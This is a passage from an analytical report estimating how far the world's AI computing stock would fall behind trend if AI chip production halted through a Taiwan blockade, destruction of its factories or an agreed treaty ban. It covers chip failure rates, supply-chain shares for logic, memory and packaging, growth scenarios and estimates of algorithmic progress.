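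This comparison relies on one machine, Titan, with GPUs from 2012. AI chips draw much more power than those GPUs did, which could make them age faster, but many have better cooling. Titan's GPUs also had manufacturing problems, and the machine went through three rounds of rework, one of them on the GPUs' circuit boards.

### Repair, lighter use and salvage

Operators could slow these losses by diagnosing faults faster, so that machines return to work sooner. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that Google uses to identify which part of a machine has failed. The system cut the time machines spent out of service by 18% for GPUs and 16% for TPUs. This would add a little capacity in every year of a halt, but it can't restore chips that have permanently failed.

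Operators could also run their chips less hard. Technicians replaced GPUs about three times as often in the larger of Meta's two research clusters as in the smaller one, and Kokolis and colleagues suggest that heavier work may be the reason. Titan's cooler GPUs lasted longer, which is consistent with this explanation.

Lighter use means less computing at first, though. Suppose, as an illustrative guess, that limiting chips to 90% of full speed cuts the annual loss from 5% to 2%. The operator would have less capacity than at full speed for almost three and a half years, and the total work done would take about seven years to catch up. Operators who expected a short halt would have no reason to limit their chips. Since every hour of computing would be more valuable than before the halt, many might use them harder.

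Stripping dead servers for parts would probably help most. If a server has four kinds of essential part, and each kind fails in 6% of servers a year, then without spares 22% of the servers stop working in the first year, although most of their parts are fine. If technicians can move parts freely between servers, they can combine the good ones into complete servers and lose only 6%. In general, the part that fails most often sets the rate of loss, because the stripped servers supply enough of everything else.

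Salvage can also keep a few dead GPUs from putting many good ones out of use. If 5% of GPUs fail at random, a third of all eight-GPU servers contain at least one dead GPU. Some jobs can use the other seven, but others need all eight. Technicians could move the working GPUs together to fill 95% of the servers and use the remaining 5% for parts.

In practice, they would recover less than this. Parts from different generations often don't fit each other, and rival companies might not share them. Nvidia's newest systems also join 72 GPUs in one rack. Kokolis and colleagues expected that technicians would have to service such systems by the rack instead of by the server, which would take much more working equipment out of service to reach one broken part.

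## How complete could a production halt be, and how long would it last?

Losing Taiwan's factories would remove roughly 85 to 95% of the world's AI chip shipments, because nearly every leading AI chip passes through the island. How long the loss lasted would depend mainly on whether the factories survived. Intact factories could recover within weeks or months, but replacing destroyed ones would take years.

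### Where each step happens

An AI chip begins as one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. A factory called a fab makes dozens of them at a time on a silicon wafer. Other fabs make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the logic die. A packaging plant then joins the dies and the memory into one unit, usually with a TSMC process called CoWoS. Finally, manufacturers mount the packaged chips on boards and build them into servers, as IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes.

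The table gives rough shares of world supply for the three steps that need the most specialised factories.

| Step | Taiwan | South Korea | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | 80–90% | under 10% | under 10% | very little |
| High-bandwidth memory | under 20% | about 80% | very little | very little |
| Advanced packaging | 85–95% | a few per cent | very little | a few per cent |

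The logic figure combines two estimates. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 90% of TSMC's total capacity is in Taiwan. Samsung in South Korea, Intel in the United States and TSMC's new plant in Arizona make most of the remaining advanced chips.

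Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, dominate high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The third large producer, Micron, is American, but its main HBM factories are in Taiwan and Japan. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components puts the world HBM market at $9.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Micron sold nearly $2 billion of HBM in an overlapping quarter, which leaves the South Korean companies with about four fifths of the market.

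Packaging is the most concentrated step. In late 2025, all of TSMC's CoWoS plants were in Taiwan, according to the trade publication I-Connect007. According to a Morgan Stanley forecast reported by SemiMedia (2025), Nvidia would use about 595,000 wafers of this packaging in 2026, with 510,000 supplied by TSMC and about 80,000 by two other companies, Amkor and ASE. About 13% of Nvidia's packaging would therefore come from outside TSMC, but ASE is also Taiwanese, and some of those wafers were for ordinary processors and car chips.

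Server assembly is harder to divide by country. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of the work, but they have plants in Mexico, the United States and elsewhere. Assembly doesn't need chip-grade clean rooms, so companies could move it more easily than the earlier steps.

Huawei's chips, about 4% of the new AI computing capacity in 2025, come from a separate manufacturing chain. That chain might survive the loss of Taiwan, although Epoch AI notes that China has difficulty making high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei's output continued and everyone else kept 13% of their packaging, about 16% of world shipments would remain. If only Huawei's output continued, 4% would remain. The initial loss would therefore be between 84% and 96%, probably in the upper part of that range.

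### The step that is hardest to replace

A halt at any of the three specialised steps could stop production of most AI chips, but AI companies have much more room to make up for a loss of logic wafers than for a loss of packaging or memory. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. (Its methodology gives slightly lower figures for packaging and logic.) Phones, computers and other products use most of the remaining logic.

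If an accident destroyed half the world's advanced logic capacity, AI companies would need 24% of what was left, and they could probably outbid phone makers for it. If it destroyed half the packaging capacity instead, AI companies would have few other buyers to outbid, and AI chip output would fall by nearly half.

Switching logic suppliers is still difficult. Getting a chip to work on another manufacturer's process takes years, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, an essay by a technology analyst. Chip designers also compete for particular production lines. CNAS reports that the TSMC lines behind Nvidia's Rubin and Google's TPUv7 have run near or above their planned capacity since late 2025, partly because TSMC has delayed maintenance.

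TSMC's Arizona plant can already make logic dies for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. When TSMC announced the first fab there in 2020, it planned for 20,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI's figures imply that the four designers used about 32,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025. AI companies need more now, and other customers also want Arizona's wafers, but the plant could still supply a significant share of AI demand. Its main limitation is that the dies still have to go to Taiwan for packaging.

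For now, losing Taiwan's packaging plants would stop most production of finished AI chips, even if every fab kept running. Losing South Korea's memory factories would have nearly as large an effect.

The companies are trying to change this. Amkor is building a packaging plant in Arizona that will probably open in 2027 or 2028, according to I-Connect007. Wccftech, citing Taiwan's *Liberty Times*, reports that TSMC plans to package chips there itself by the end of 2027. But TrendForce, a market research firm, described TSMC's first packaging plant in Arizona as designed for a different process, which would leave CoWoS in Taiwan. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* reports that Nvidia has also made agreements worth nearly $3 billion with Amkor to expand packaging. Nvidia is investing billions more at the Taiwanese company SPIL.

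### Chips already on their way

A wafer typically spends about three months in the fab, and longer for the most complex designs. Epoch AI assumes the chip is sold ten weeks after its wafer is finished, and about eight weeks after packaging starts. A chip sold today therefore began as a blank wafer more than five months ago.

If fabs stopped starting new wafers but every later step continued, chip deliveries would continue for about five months as they would have without the halt. Many fewer chips would be delivered after an abrupt loss of Taiwan, because half-finished wafers and packages would be stuck there. Only finished chips outside the island could still reach customers.

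Nvidia's accounts give an idea of how many finished chips are waiting to be sold. According to Epoch AI, the company held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, including $8.8 billion of finished goods. About $2.5 billion of the finished goods were H200s, which Nvidia probably meant to sell in China once export rules allowed it. Nvidia reported revenue of $57 billion and a gross margin of 73.4% for the quarter to October 2025, so the goods it sold that quarter cost it about $15 billion. At that rate, the other $6.3 billion of finished goods would have lasted about five weeks. The roughly 700,000 H200s would have added 3.5% to the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

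The next table converts these delays into growth, assuming the total sold was growing 2.5-fold a year. The rows are alternatives, so their figures can't be added together.

| What stops | Which chips can still arrive | Further deliveries | Rise in total sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in Taiwan at once | Finished chips | about 5 weeks | 9% |
| Fabs, but not packaging | Those from finished wafers too | about 10 weeks | 19% |
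| Only the start of new wafers | Those from all wafers in process | about 5 months | 50% |

The first row assumes, probably too generously, that other designers hold as much finished stock as Nvidia and that none of it is in Taiwan. The last row depends on a steady supply of memory, and Nvidia seems to keep little in stock. If high-bandwidth memory made up half of the raw materials for its AI chips, as Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia had two or three weeks' supply in January 2026. A stoppage in South Korea would therefore reduce deliveries after about ten weeks, once companies had used up the stored memory and sold the chips already in packaging.

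The stock of running chips would keep growing after sales stopped, because chips waited an estimated three to six months for installation at the end of 2025. That wait may have shortened since. Nvidia says its largest customers brought their first Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. But this is a supplier's account of its best-prepared customers, and some buyers still have to wait for buildings and power. With a wait of one to six months, the running stock would grow for another two to seven months after an abrupt loss of Taiwan, or six to eleven months if only new wafers stopped.

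How soon deliveries recover also depends on whether partly processed wafers survive the stoppage. If they do, deliveries resume soon after the factories reopen. If they spoil, the factories have to start with blank wafers, and the first new chips reach customers about five months after reopening. A six-month closure could then cause an eleven-month gap in deliveries.

### Four kinds of halt

This table gives estimates of the share of shipments lost and the time to recover, the two inputs for any calculation. The recovery times are judgements based on the evidence below, and those for a blockade or destruction are especially uncertain.

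| Kind of halt | Shipments lost at first | Recovery after the cause ends |
|---|---|---|
| Short interruption, equipment intact | Up to 96%, often far less | Days to 3 months |
| Blockade of Taiwan lasting months | 84–96% | 3–9 months |
| Destruction of Taiwan's factories | 84–96% | 2–3 years for a partial supply, perhaps 5 for the old volume |
| Agreed halt to AI chip production | Up to 100% | About 5 months, if other chips stay in production |

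#### Short interruptions

Fabs have recovered quickly from disruptions that left most of their equipment intact. After a strong earthquake in Taiwan in April 2024, TSMC said that more than 70% of its machines were working again within ten hours. Samsung's factory in Austin, Texas, took about six weeks to return to normal after a winter storm cut off its power in February 2021. The following month, a fire damaged part of a factory in Japan where Renesas made chips for cars. Renesas restarted production after four weeks and regained full output after just over three months.

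None of these cases involved a whole country's chip industry. When one factory fails, suppliers can send engineers and spare parts from elsewhere, but they would have trouble helping dozens of factories at once. TSMC also has little spare capacity on its busiest lines to make up lost production. Even a short interruption could therefore leave chip supply several weeks behind where it would have been for a long time.

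#### A blockade

A blockade could stop production without damaging any factory. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and stores only enough natural gas for a couple of weeks. Its fabs also need foreign chemicals, machine parts and technicians. Finished chips would be hard to export even if production continued.

No modern chip industry has gone through a blockade lasting months, so the recovery time is uncertain. Recovery would probably take longer than the six weeks it took in Austin, because machines would have stood idle for longer, most wafers in process might have spoiled and suppliers would have to rebuild stocks. It should take much less time than building new fabs. Three months is a plausible recovery time if Taiwan kept essential equipment powered, and nine months is plausible if it did not and production had to restart with new wafers.

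A partial blockade, or a fuel shortage with some other cause, might reduce chip output without stopping it. The Asset, a financial magazine, reported in 2026 that energy shortages from the crisis in the Middle East could push up chip prices. In a shortage, the government would have to choose which factories received electricity. Factories that package AI chips would be strong candidates, since little of that work can be done elsewhere.

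#### Destruction of the factories

TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in January 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build, according to Stratechery. CNAS gives two to four years, sometimes longer. Wei expected the $52–56 billion that TSMC planned to invest in 2026 to add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027. These timetables are for an intact company with experienced staff. TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and opened it in late 2024, with help from Taiwanese engineers who might not be available after a war.

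Packaging capacity can grow faster. According to Epoch AI, TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later, almost a fivefold increase. So although the loss of packaging would do the most to stop AI chip production at first, packaging might be among the quickest steps to replace. Amkor and others could combine dies from Arizona with South Korean memory if they had the machines and knew the process well enough.

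Such a supply might begin within two or three years, but returning to the old volume would take longer. The Arizona fab depends on research and materials from Taiwan, and every new fab for the most advanced chips needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Manufacturers around the world would be ordering these machines at the same time.

#### Would losing Taiwan cost a decade?

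In 2022, two specialists in American chip policy said that losing Taiwan would set the industry back by at least a decade. An accompanying article predicted that world production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a later essay, contrasts this with a report that estimated other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC.

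The specialists' main argument was that a country could build a fab in a few years, but its engineers would then have to relearn how to make complex chips with few defects. Much of that knowledge was proprietary to TSMC and held by its staff. Samsung and Intel could not simply take over, because they also relied on supplies from Taiwan.

Part of that argument has weakened since then. TSMC has trained a workforce in Arizona and makes four-nanometre chips there. NVIDIA's *The Engines of American-Made Intelligence* announced the first Blackwell wafer from the plant. U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) says TSMC has raised its planned American investment to $265 billion, for 12 facilities that would include packaging. Most of this is still a plan. According to CNAS, in May 2026 TSMC had sold all the future output of its fourth Arizona fab but had not started building it.

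SemiAnalysis reports that 87% of TSMC's employees work in Taiwan. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, thought the United States was unlikely to achieve any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

The two estimates also measure different things. The 15-year estimate covers the whole world's chip supply, including chips for phones, cars and household appliances. AI chips are a small part of that supply by volume, and their buyers can pay more than almost anyone else. Companies other than TSMC have about 10% of the world's advanced logic capacity, roughly the amount that the four AI chip designers used in 2025. The 20-month estimate covers only the time rivals would need to match TSMC's technology, and producing in large quantities would take longer.

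If TSMC's plants in Taiwan were destroyed in 2026, five years is a reasonable middle estimate for restoring AI chip shipments to their former volume. A decade looks too pessimistic for that, though it may be right for replacing everything TSMC does in Taiwan. The five-year estimate should fall as packaging plants open in Arizona, but it could rise again if AI chips came to use a much larger share of the world's logic wafers.

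#### An agreed halt

Governments could also stop AI chip production by treaty to slow the development of AI, though the best-known detailed draft would let factories keep making AI chips under inspection. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI, published that draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. It would require owners of existing chips to move any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to a registered and monitored data centre, and would limit how much computation anyone could use to train a model.

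Such a treaty would slow AI progress by limiting the use of chips, even if the number of chips kept growing. A halt that stopped production but left existing chips unrestricted might be easier to inspect, since a few packaging plants handle nearly all AI chips, but owners could still train larger models on the chips they already had.

The wording of a ban would determine how many more chips arrived. A ban on starting new wafers would allow about five months of further deliveries, while a ban on sales would allow none. If governments announced either ban long in advance, companies would have time to build up stocks.

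Production could restart fairly easily after an agreed halt. Many of the fabs that make AI chips also make chips for phones and computers, so their staff would stay in practice. Memory makers could switch their HBM lines to ordinary memory and might produce more gigabytes than before, since HBM needs three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte, according to CNAS. The specialised packaging lines would have the least other work. If their owners maintained them, the first new chips could reach customers about five months after governments lifted the ban.

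Companies would have little reason to expand during a long ban. TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, and CNAS identifies this as a direct cause of the 2026 chip shortage. After a three-year ban, factories might soon return to their old output, but the fabs that companies would otherwise have built would still be two to four years away.

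## How far would total computing power fall behind its trend?

At the baseline values, a full halt of one year would leave the world with 38% of the AI computing power otherwise expected. Two years would leave 14%, and three years 5.5%. Most of the gap would come from chips that were never made, and very little from chips that broke, so its size depends far more on how fast the stock would have grown than on how fast it wears out.

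### The stock equation

The stock changes each year by shipments minus failures. To put this in symbols, suppose *S* is the stock at the start of a year and *d* is the share of it that fails during the year. If *N* is the new capacity that arrives during the year and still works at the end, then

stock a year later = (1 − *d*) × *S* + *N*

In a normal year, total computing power grows 2.5-fold. With a 5% failure rate, old chips supply 0.95 times the starting capacity, and new chips supply the other 1.55 times.

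In a full halt, *N* is zero. The stock shrinks to 95% of its size each year, while the trend (the path it would have followed without a halt) rises 2.5-fold. After *n* years,

share of trend = (0.95 / 2.5)ⁿ = 0.38ⁿ

| Years of full halt | Stock | Trend | Share of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 1 | 95 | 250 | 38% |
| 2 | 90 | 625 | 14% |
| 3 | 86 | 1,563 | 5.5% |

The clock in this table starts when deliveries end, which could be weeks or months after the factories stop.

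Chip designers had sold about 32.5 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2026. If all of them were working and deliveries had ended then, about 31 million would still be working in the middle of 2027, compared with 81 million on trend. Fewer than 2 million of the 50 million shortfall would come from chips breaking, and the other 49 million would come from chips that were never delivered.

### Missing growth and decay

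Even if no chips failed, a one-year halt in production would leave total computing power at 40% of its trend. With 5% of chips failing each year, it would be at 38%. After a three-year halt, it would be at 6.4% of trend without failures and 5.5% with them. Failures would reduce computing power as much as the missing growth only if 60% of the world's AI chips failed every year.

The failure rate is uncertain. If it is 1% a year, total computing power after a one-year halt would be 40% of its trend level, compared with 36% if the rate is 10%. The next table gives results for a three-year halt at different failure and growth rates.

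| Normal growth of the stock | 1% fail a year | 5% fail a year | 10% fail a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× a year | 12.1% | 10.7% | 9.1% |
| 2.5× a year | 6.2% | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| 3× a year | 3.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% |

A tenfold increase in the failure rate lowers the result by a quarter (middle row), while raising normal growth from 2-fold to 3-fold lowers it by 70% (middle column). Both growth rates are within the range of published estimates. Shipments grew about 2.2-fold in the year to June 2026, while Epoch AI's older trend line, fitted to sales since 2022, has a 90% interval of 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold.

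Epoch AI ran a similar test on its February 2025 estimate of the world's Nvidia chips. It first assumed that lifespans vary around an average of five years, then tried averages of three and nine. The estimated growth rate was 2.3-fold a year in all three cases.

Lifespans matter more once new chips stop arriving. If Epoch AI's assumption of a five-year lifespan were right, a stock that had grown 2.5-fold a year would keep 96% of its capacity after one year of a halt, 88% after two and 73% after three. That 73% would be 4.7% of trend, the same as with a constant 10% annual loss. An average life of three years is unlikely given Titan's failure records, but it would leave only a third of the capacity after a three-year halt, or 2.1% of trend. Even then, the missing growth would reduce computing power relative to trend by a factor of almost sixteen, compared with a factor of three from failures.

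### Partial halts

A partial halt could mean that shipments stop growing but continue at their old rate. The stock of chips would then still nearly double in a year. In a normal year, new chips add 1.55 times the starting stock, but only because shipments grow 2.5-fold during the year. Shipments held at their starting rate would add slightly less than the starting stock.

That starting rate follows from the growth rate. A stock that compounds steadily to 2.5 times its size in a year grows at a continuous rate of 92% a year (the natural logarithm of 2.5 is 0.916). Replacing failed chips takes another 5%, so shipments start at about 97% of the stock a year. If shipments stay at that initial level, they add capacity equal to 0.97 of the starting stock over the year. Measured against the starting stock, about 0.94 of new capacity and 0.95 of old capacity still work at the end of the year, for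 a total of 1.89.

Sales data give nearly the same result. Epoch AI's estimates for the third quarter of 2025 add up to 3.9 million H100-equivalents, a pace of 15.6 million a year. By the end of that quarter, the designers had sold 16.5 million in total, so a year of shipments at that pace would equal about 94% of the stock. With 5% failures, another year at that pace would have multiplied the stock by about 1.87.

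If only a share *k* of the old shipments continues, then after one year

stock = (0.95 + 0.94 × *k*) × starting stock

An 80% cut leaves *k* at 0.2, so the stock rises 1.14-fold. Losing Taiwan would leave between 4% and 16% of world shipments, and the table also includes both ends of that range.

| Shipments that continue | Stock after 1 year | Share of trend | Stock after 3 years | Share of trend |
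|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95× | 38% | 0.86× | 5.5% |
| 4% | 0.99× | 40% | 0.96× | 6.2% |
| 16% | 1.10× | 44% | 1.29× | 8.2% |
| 20% | 1.14× | 46% | 1.40× | 8.9% |
| 100%, without growth | 1.89× | 76% | 3.55× | 23% |

Shipments at only about 5% of the old rate would replace all the chips that fail, so losing Taiwan would leave the world's stock roughly level or growing slowly. After an 80% cut in shipments, the stock would still grow, but a year later it would be at 46% of trend, not much above the 38% left by a full halt.

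If annual shipments were frozen, the stock of computing power would still grow 1.89-fold in the first year, but only 1.45-fold in the second and 1.29-fold in the third, because the same number of H100-equivalents would be added to a larger stock each year. At a 5% annual failure rate, it would take many decades for annual failures to match annual shipments and growth to stop, at about 19 times the starting stock.

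### Three recoveries from a one-year halt

After a one-year halt, how far the stock remains below its trend depends on later shipments. The calculations below ignore failures, so the stock is still 100 when the halt ends, which is 40% of the 250 it would otherwise have reached.

| Year | Old path | Shipments return to old trend | Shipments resume where they stopped | Stock grows 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
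| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 250 | 100 (40%) | 100 (40%) | 100 (40%) |
| 2 | 625 | 475 (76%) | 250 (40%) | 150 (24%) |
| 3 | 1,563 | 1,413 (90%) | 625 (40%) | 225 (14%) |
| 4 | 3,906 | 3,756 (96%) | 1,563 (40%) | 338 (9%) |

#### Shipments return to their old trend

In this recovery, the halt causes a temporary level shock. Factories deliver as much in the year after the halt as they would have without it. The old path rises by 375 that year, from 250 to 625, so the actual stock rises from 100 to 475. The 150 lost during the halt is never made up, but it becomes smaller relative to the stock as the stock grows. A year after the halt ends, the stock is less than four months behind its old path, and after another year it is about six weeks behind.

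The factories would have to ship 375 in the year after the halt, more than six times the 60 they shipped, on the same scale, in the last year before it. Two years of expansion at the old pace would have raised output that much, so companies would have to keep building fabs, packaging plants and memory lines throughout the halt while earning nothing from new AI chips. Somebody would also have to pay for data centres and power connections before there were chips to put in them, because the stock would grow almost fivefold in the year after the halt.

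Some producers can expand very quickly. In one quarter of 2026, Broadcom doubled the TPU capacity it shipped, mostly by making about 65% more chips, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But Broadcom could compete with other suppliers for packaging and memory, an option the industry as a whole doesn't have.

Demand looks less likely to slow the recovery. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If that continued during a halt, buyers would be waiting for the first new chips, unless a war or a financial crash had cut demand.

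A full return to trend is therefore plausible after a stoppage of a few weeks but unlikely after a year-long one. To close the gap within a year of restarting, factories would have to ship 525 instead of 375, 40% more than the old trend. TSMC's busiest lines had little spare capacity in 2026.

#### Shipments resume from where they stopped

In this scenario, factories restart at the rate they had reached when the halt began, and output then grows as fast as before. Total computing power follows the path it would have taken without the halt, but one year late, so it stays permanently at 40% of trend.

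It requires much less of the factories, which must survive and keep enough staff to restart but don't have to expand during the halt. Afterwards, investment has to grow at its old pace and customers have to want the extra chips. A blockade or an agreed ban that left the equipment intact could meet these conditions. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that one way the factories could survive is if China and the United States bargain over access to them as part of a settlement.

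If the first new chips took another five months to reach customers after production restarted, the gap in deliveries would last 17 months, and total computing power would settle at 27% of its trend instead of 40%.

Better chip designs could reduce the shortfall. Engineers can keep working on the next generation while factories are closed, and Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. If designers managed a normal year's improvement during the halt, factories restarted with the new chips, and spending resumed at its old level, shipments would restart at 1.49 times the computing power they had when they stopped. The stock would then reach 52% of trend after one year and 56% after two, and approach 60% in the long run. This is probably optimistic, because designers need to test real chips, and some improvements come from new manufacturing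 processes that nobody could introduce during a halt.

#### The stock grows more slowly

If the stock grows only 1.5-fold a year after the halt, it falls from 40% of trend to 24% after one year and 14% after two, and the delay grows by almost seven months a year. This growth shock would soon reduce computing power by more than the halt itself.

If spending on chips stopped increasing while chips kept improving at their recent rate, the world could expect growth of about 1.5-fold a year. Growth is normally 2.5-fold because each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much performance as a year earlier and buyers spend about 1.7 times as many dollars. Chips may improve by less than 1.5-fold a year, since the recent rate includes an unusually large gain from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the historical improvement at about 30% a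 year.

The table also assumes that shipments restart at about 44% of their old rate, because at a higher rate the stock would grow by more than half in the first year. If shipments restarted at the full old rate and then grew 1.5-fold a year, the stock would be at 34% of trend after one year, 24% after two and 16% after three. The stock would grow faster than 1.5-fold a year at first and slow to that rate later, so the growth shock would take longer to show.

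The halt might cause such a shock if it permanently changed what investors were willing to fund. They might refuse to finance chip factories that another war could destroy, or lose interest in AI after a year without expansion. Customers might also find that better methods let them do enough with the chips they had. In each case, growth would be slower even if the factories were in perfect condition.

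Destroyed factories would not necessarily cause a growth shock, because new factories could eventually bring growth back to 2.5-fold a year after several years of very low shipments. If the stock grew 1.5-fold a year for two years after the halt and then returned to its old growth rate, it would stay at 14% of trend, and the whole episode would count as one deep level shock.

### Would the trend have continued?

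A company can gain chips during a halt even as the world's total shrinks. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. Suppose two such companies had 20% when a halt began and outbid others until they had 40% a year later. Their computing power would have risen 1.9-fold, even after some chips failed. If it would otherwise have quadrupled, as OpenAI's did in recent years, they would be at 48% of their trend, compared with 38% for the world as a whole.

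Companies already trade capacity in this way. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents from its competitor xAI. But two companies that together held 20% of the stock could increase their computing power at most fivefold, and only if everyone else gave up all their chips.

A larger uncertainty is whether the stock would have kept growing 2.5-fold a year without a halt. If a lack of money, power or buildings would have slowed that growth anyway, a halt would cause a smaller shortfall than calculated.

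Money may soon limit growth in chip shipments. Epoch AI expects investment in AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or almost 1% of the world's economic output. If each dollar buys 49% more performance every year, spending must rise by 68% a year for shipments to grow 2.5-fold annually. After three years, annual spending would be about $4.7 trillion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. To keep increasing investment, these companies would need to borrow more, find outside investors or earn much more from AI.

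Electricity could be just as hard to supply. *Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)* reports that the performance of the largest AI computing systems grew 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold. The systems' power needs doubled every year and their hardware costs rose 1.9-fold. The world's AI chips already use tens of gigawatts, which Epoch AI compares to the consumption of New York state. If that also doubled every year, AI chips would use about eight times as much power as the state within three years.

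Neither limit had clearly stopped growth by 2026. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months, so builders were still finding enough power and space for very large sites. Growth could also exceed 2.5-fold if AI revenue were high enough to pay for it. But a steady slowdown is plausible enough to justify calculating its effect.

The table compares a full halt in chip production with three scenarios in which production continues. It includes a 5% annual failure rate and shows the stock remaining after a halt as a share of the stock expected without one.

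| What would have happened without a halt | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stock grows 2.5× a year | 38% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Spending stays flat, chips improve 49% a year | 45% | 24% | 14% |
| Shipments stay flat | 50% | 33% | 24% |

The effect of a one-year halt depends little on whether shipments would have kept growing on trend or stayed flat. The world would have between two fifths and half of the computing power it would otherwise have had, because even flat shipments would nearly have doubled the stock in that year. The assumption matters much more for a three-year halt, which would leave the world with one eighteenth of the expected computing power if the trend would have continued, but about one quarter if shipments would have stayed flat.

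A shortage of electricity would also reduce the loss. If new chips would have sat in warehouses waiting for power connections, a halt in deliveries would not reduce usable computing power until there were enough connections for the chips already delivered. Utilities and builders could also catch up during the halt, so owners could switch on new chips sooner once shipments resumed.

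## Would algorithms keep improving on a fixed stock of chips?

Algorithms would probably keep improving during a halt, but more slowly each year. In a simple model of research on a fixed stock of chips, training methods become about 7 times as efficient in three years, compared with 27 times at the baseline rate. The gain could be as low as threefold if much of the recent progress came from training ever larger models. It could be well above sevenfold if AI systems take over more of the research.

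### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The baseline rate is close to the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which is based on more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 that measure how well a model predicts text. The computation needed to reach a fixed score halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year.

Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts scores from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) on a single scale. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used the length of the tasks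 that AI agents can complete. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys the estimates and adds its author's guess. The highest figure is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute.

| Source | Improvement a year | Range |
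|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8× | 1.8× to 5.3× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 2× to 37× |
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5× | not given |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Epoch AI (author's guess) | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| MIRI (catching up) | 60× | not given |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts algorithmic progress at 2- to 6-fold a year. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that it was about 4-fold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

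Much of the spread in the estimates comes from differences in what researchers measured, and even the data that Mertens and colleagues collected can produce several answers. Improvements shared by all developers cut the computation needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year. But for one modest score, the smallest model from a major developer to reach it used a fiftieth of the computation of the first model that did, a drop of at least 6-fold a year. Including small developers makes the total drop nearly 8,000-fold.

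Small models can improve this quickly partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger model's output. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an older model, BERT, with 3% of the training computation. That 3% excludes the computation used to train BERT itself. During a halt, developers could keep making versions of the best existing models that need less computation, but this alone would do little to produce a better model.

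At the frontier, larger training runs have mattered more than better methods. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance differences between frontier models to training computation. The top-scoring model at the end of their dataset used nearly 5,000 times as much as the one at the start. They expect frontier progress to slow, perhaps significantly, if computing power grows more slowly. Their dataset ends in March 2025, so it excludes most of the recent gains from post-training, when developers turn a general text predictor into a useful assistant or agent.

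All the estimates are shaky because developers rarely publish how much computation they used. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and took about a fifth of the training computation. Taken literally, that comparison implies a 244-million-fold improvement a year. The 2024 estimate used more careful statistics, but it assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. One critic calculated that correcting this could make the growth rate up to nine times slower. Using updated data, Epoch AI widens that estimate's range to 1.5- to 64-fold a year.

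The baseline value of 3 is at the low end of the central estimates. A higher value would better describe how quickly algorithms reduce the compute needed for old capabilities than how quickly they improve the best models.

### How much of the progress came from larger models?

Most of these estimates assume that a better method reduces the computation needed by the same factor at any scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this by training small language models, changing one component at a time, and measuring how much computation each version took to reach the same accuracy.

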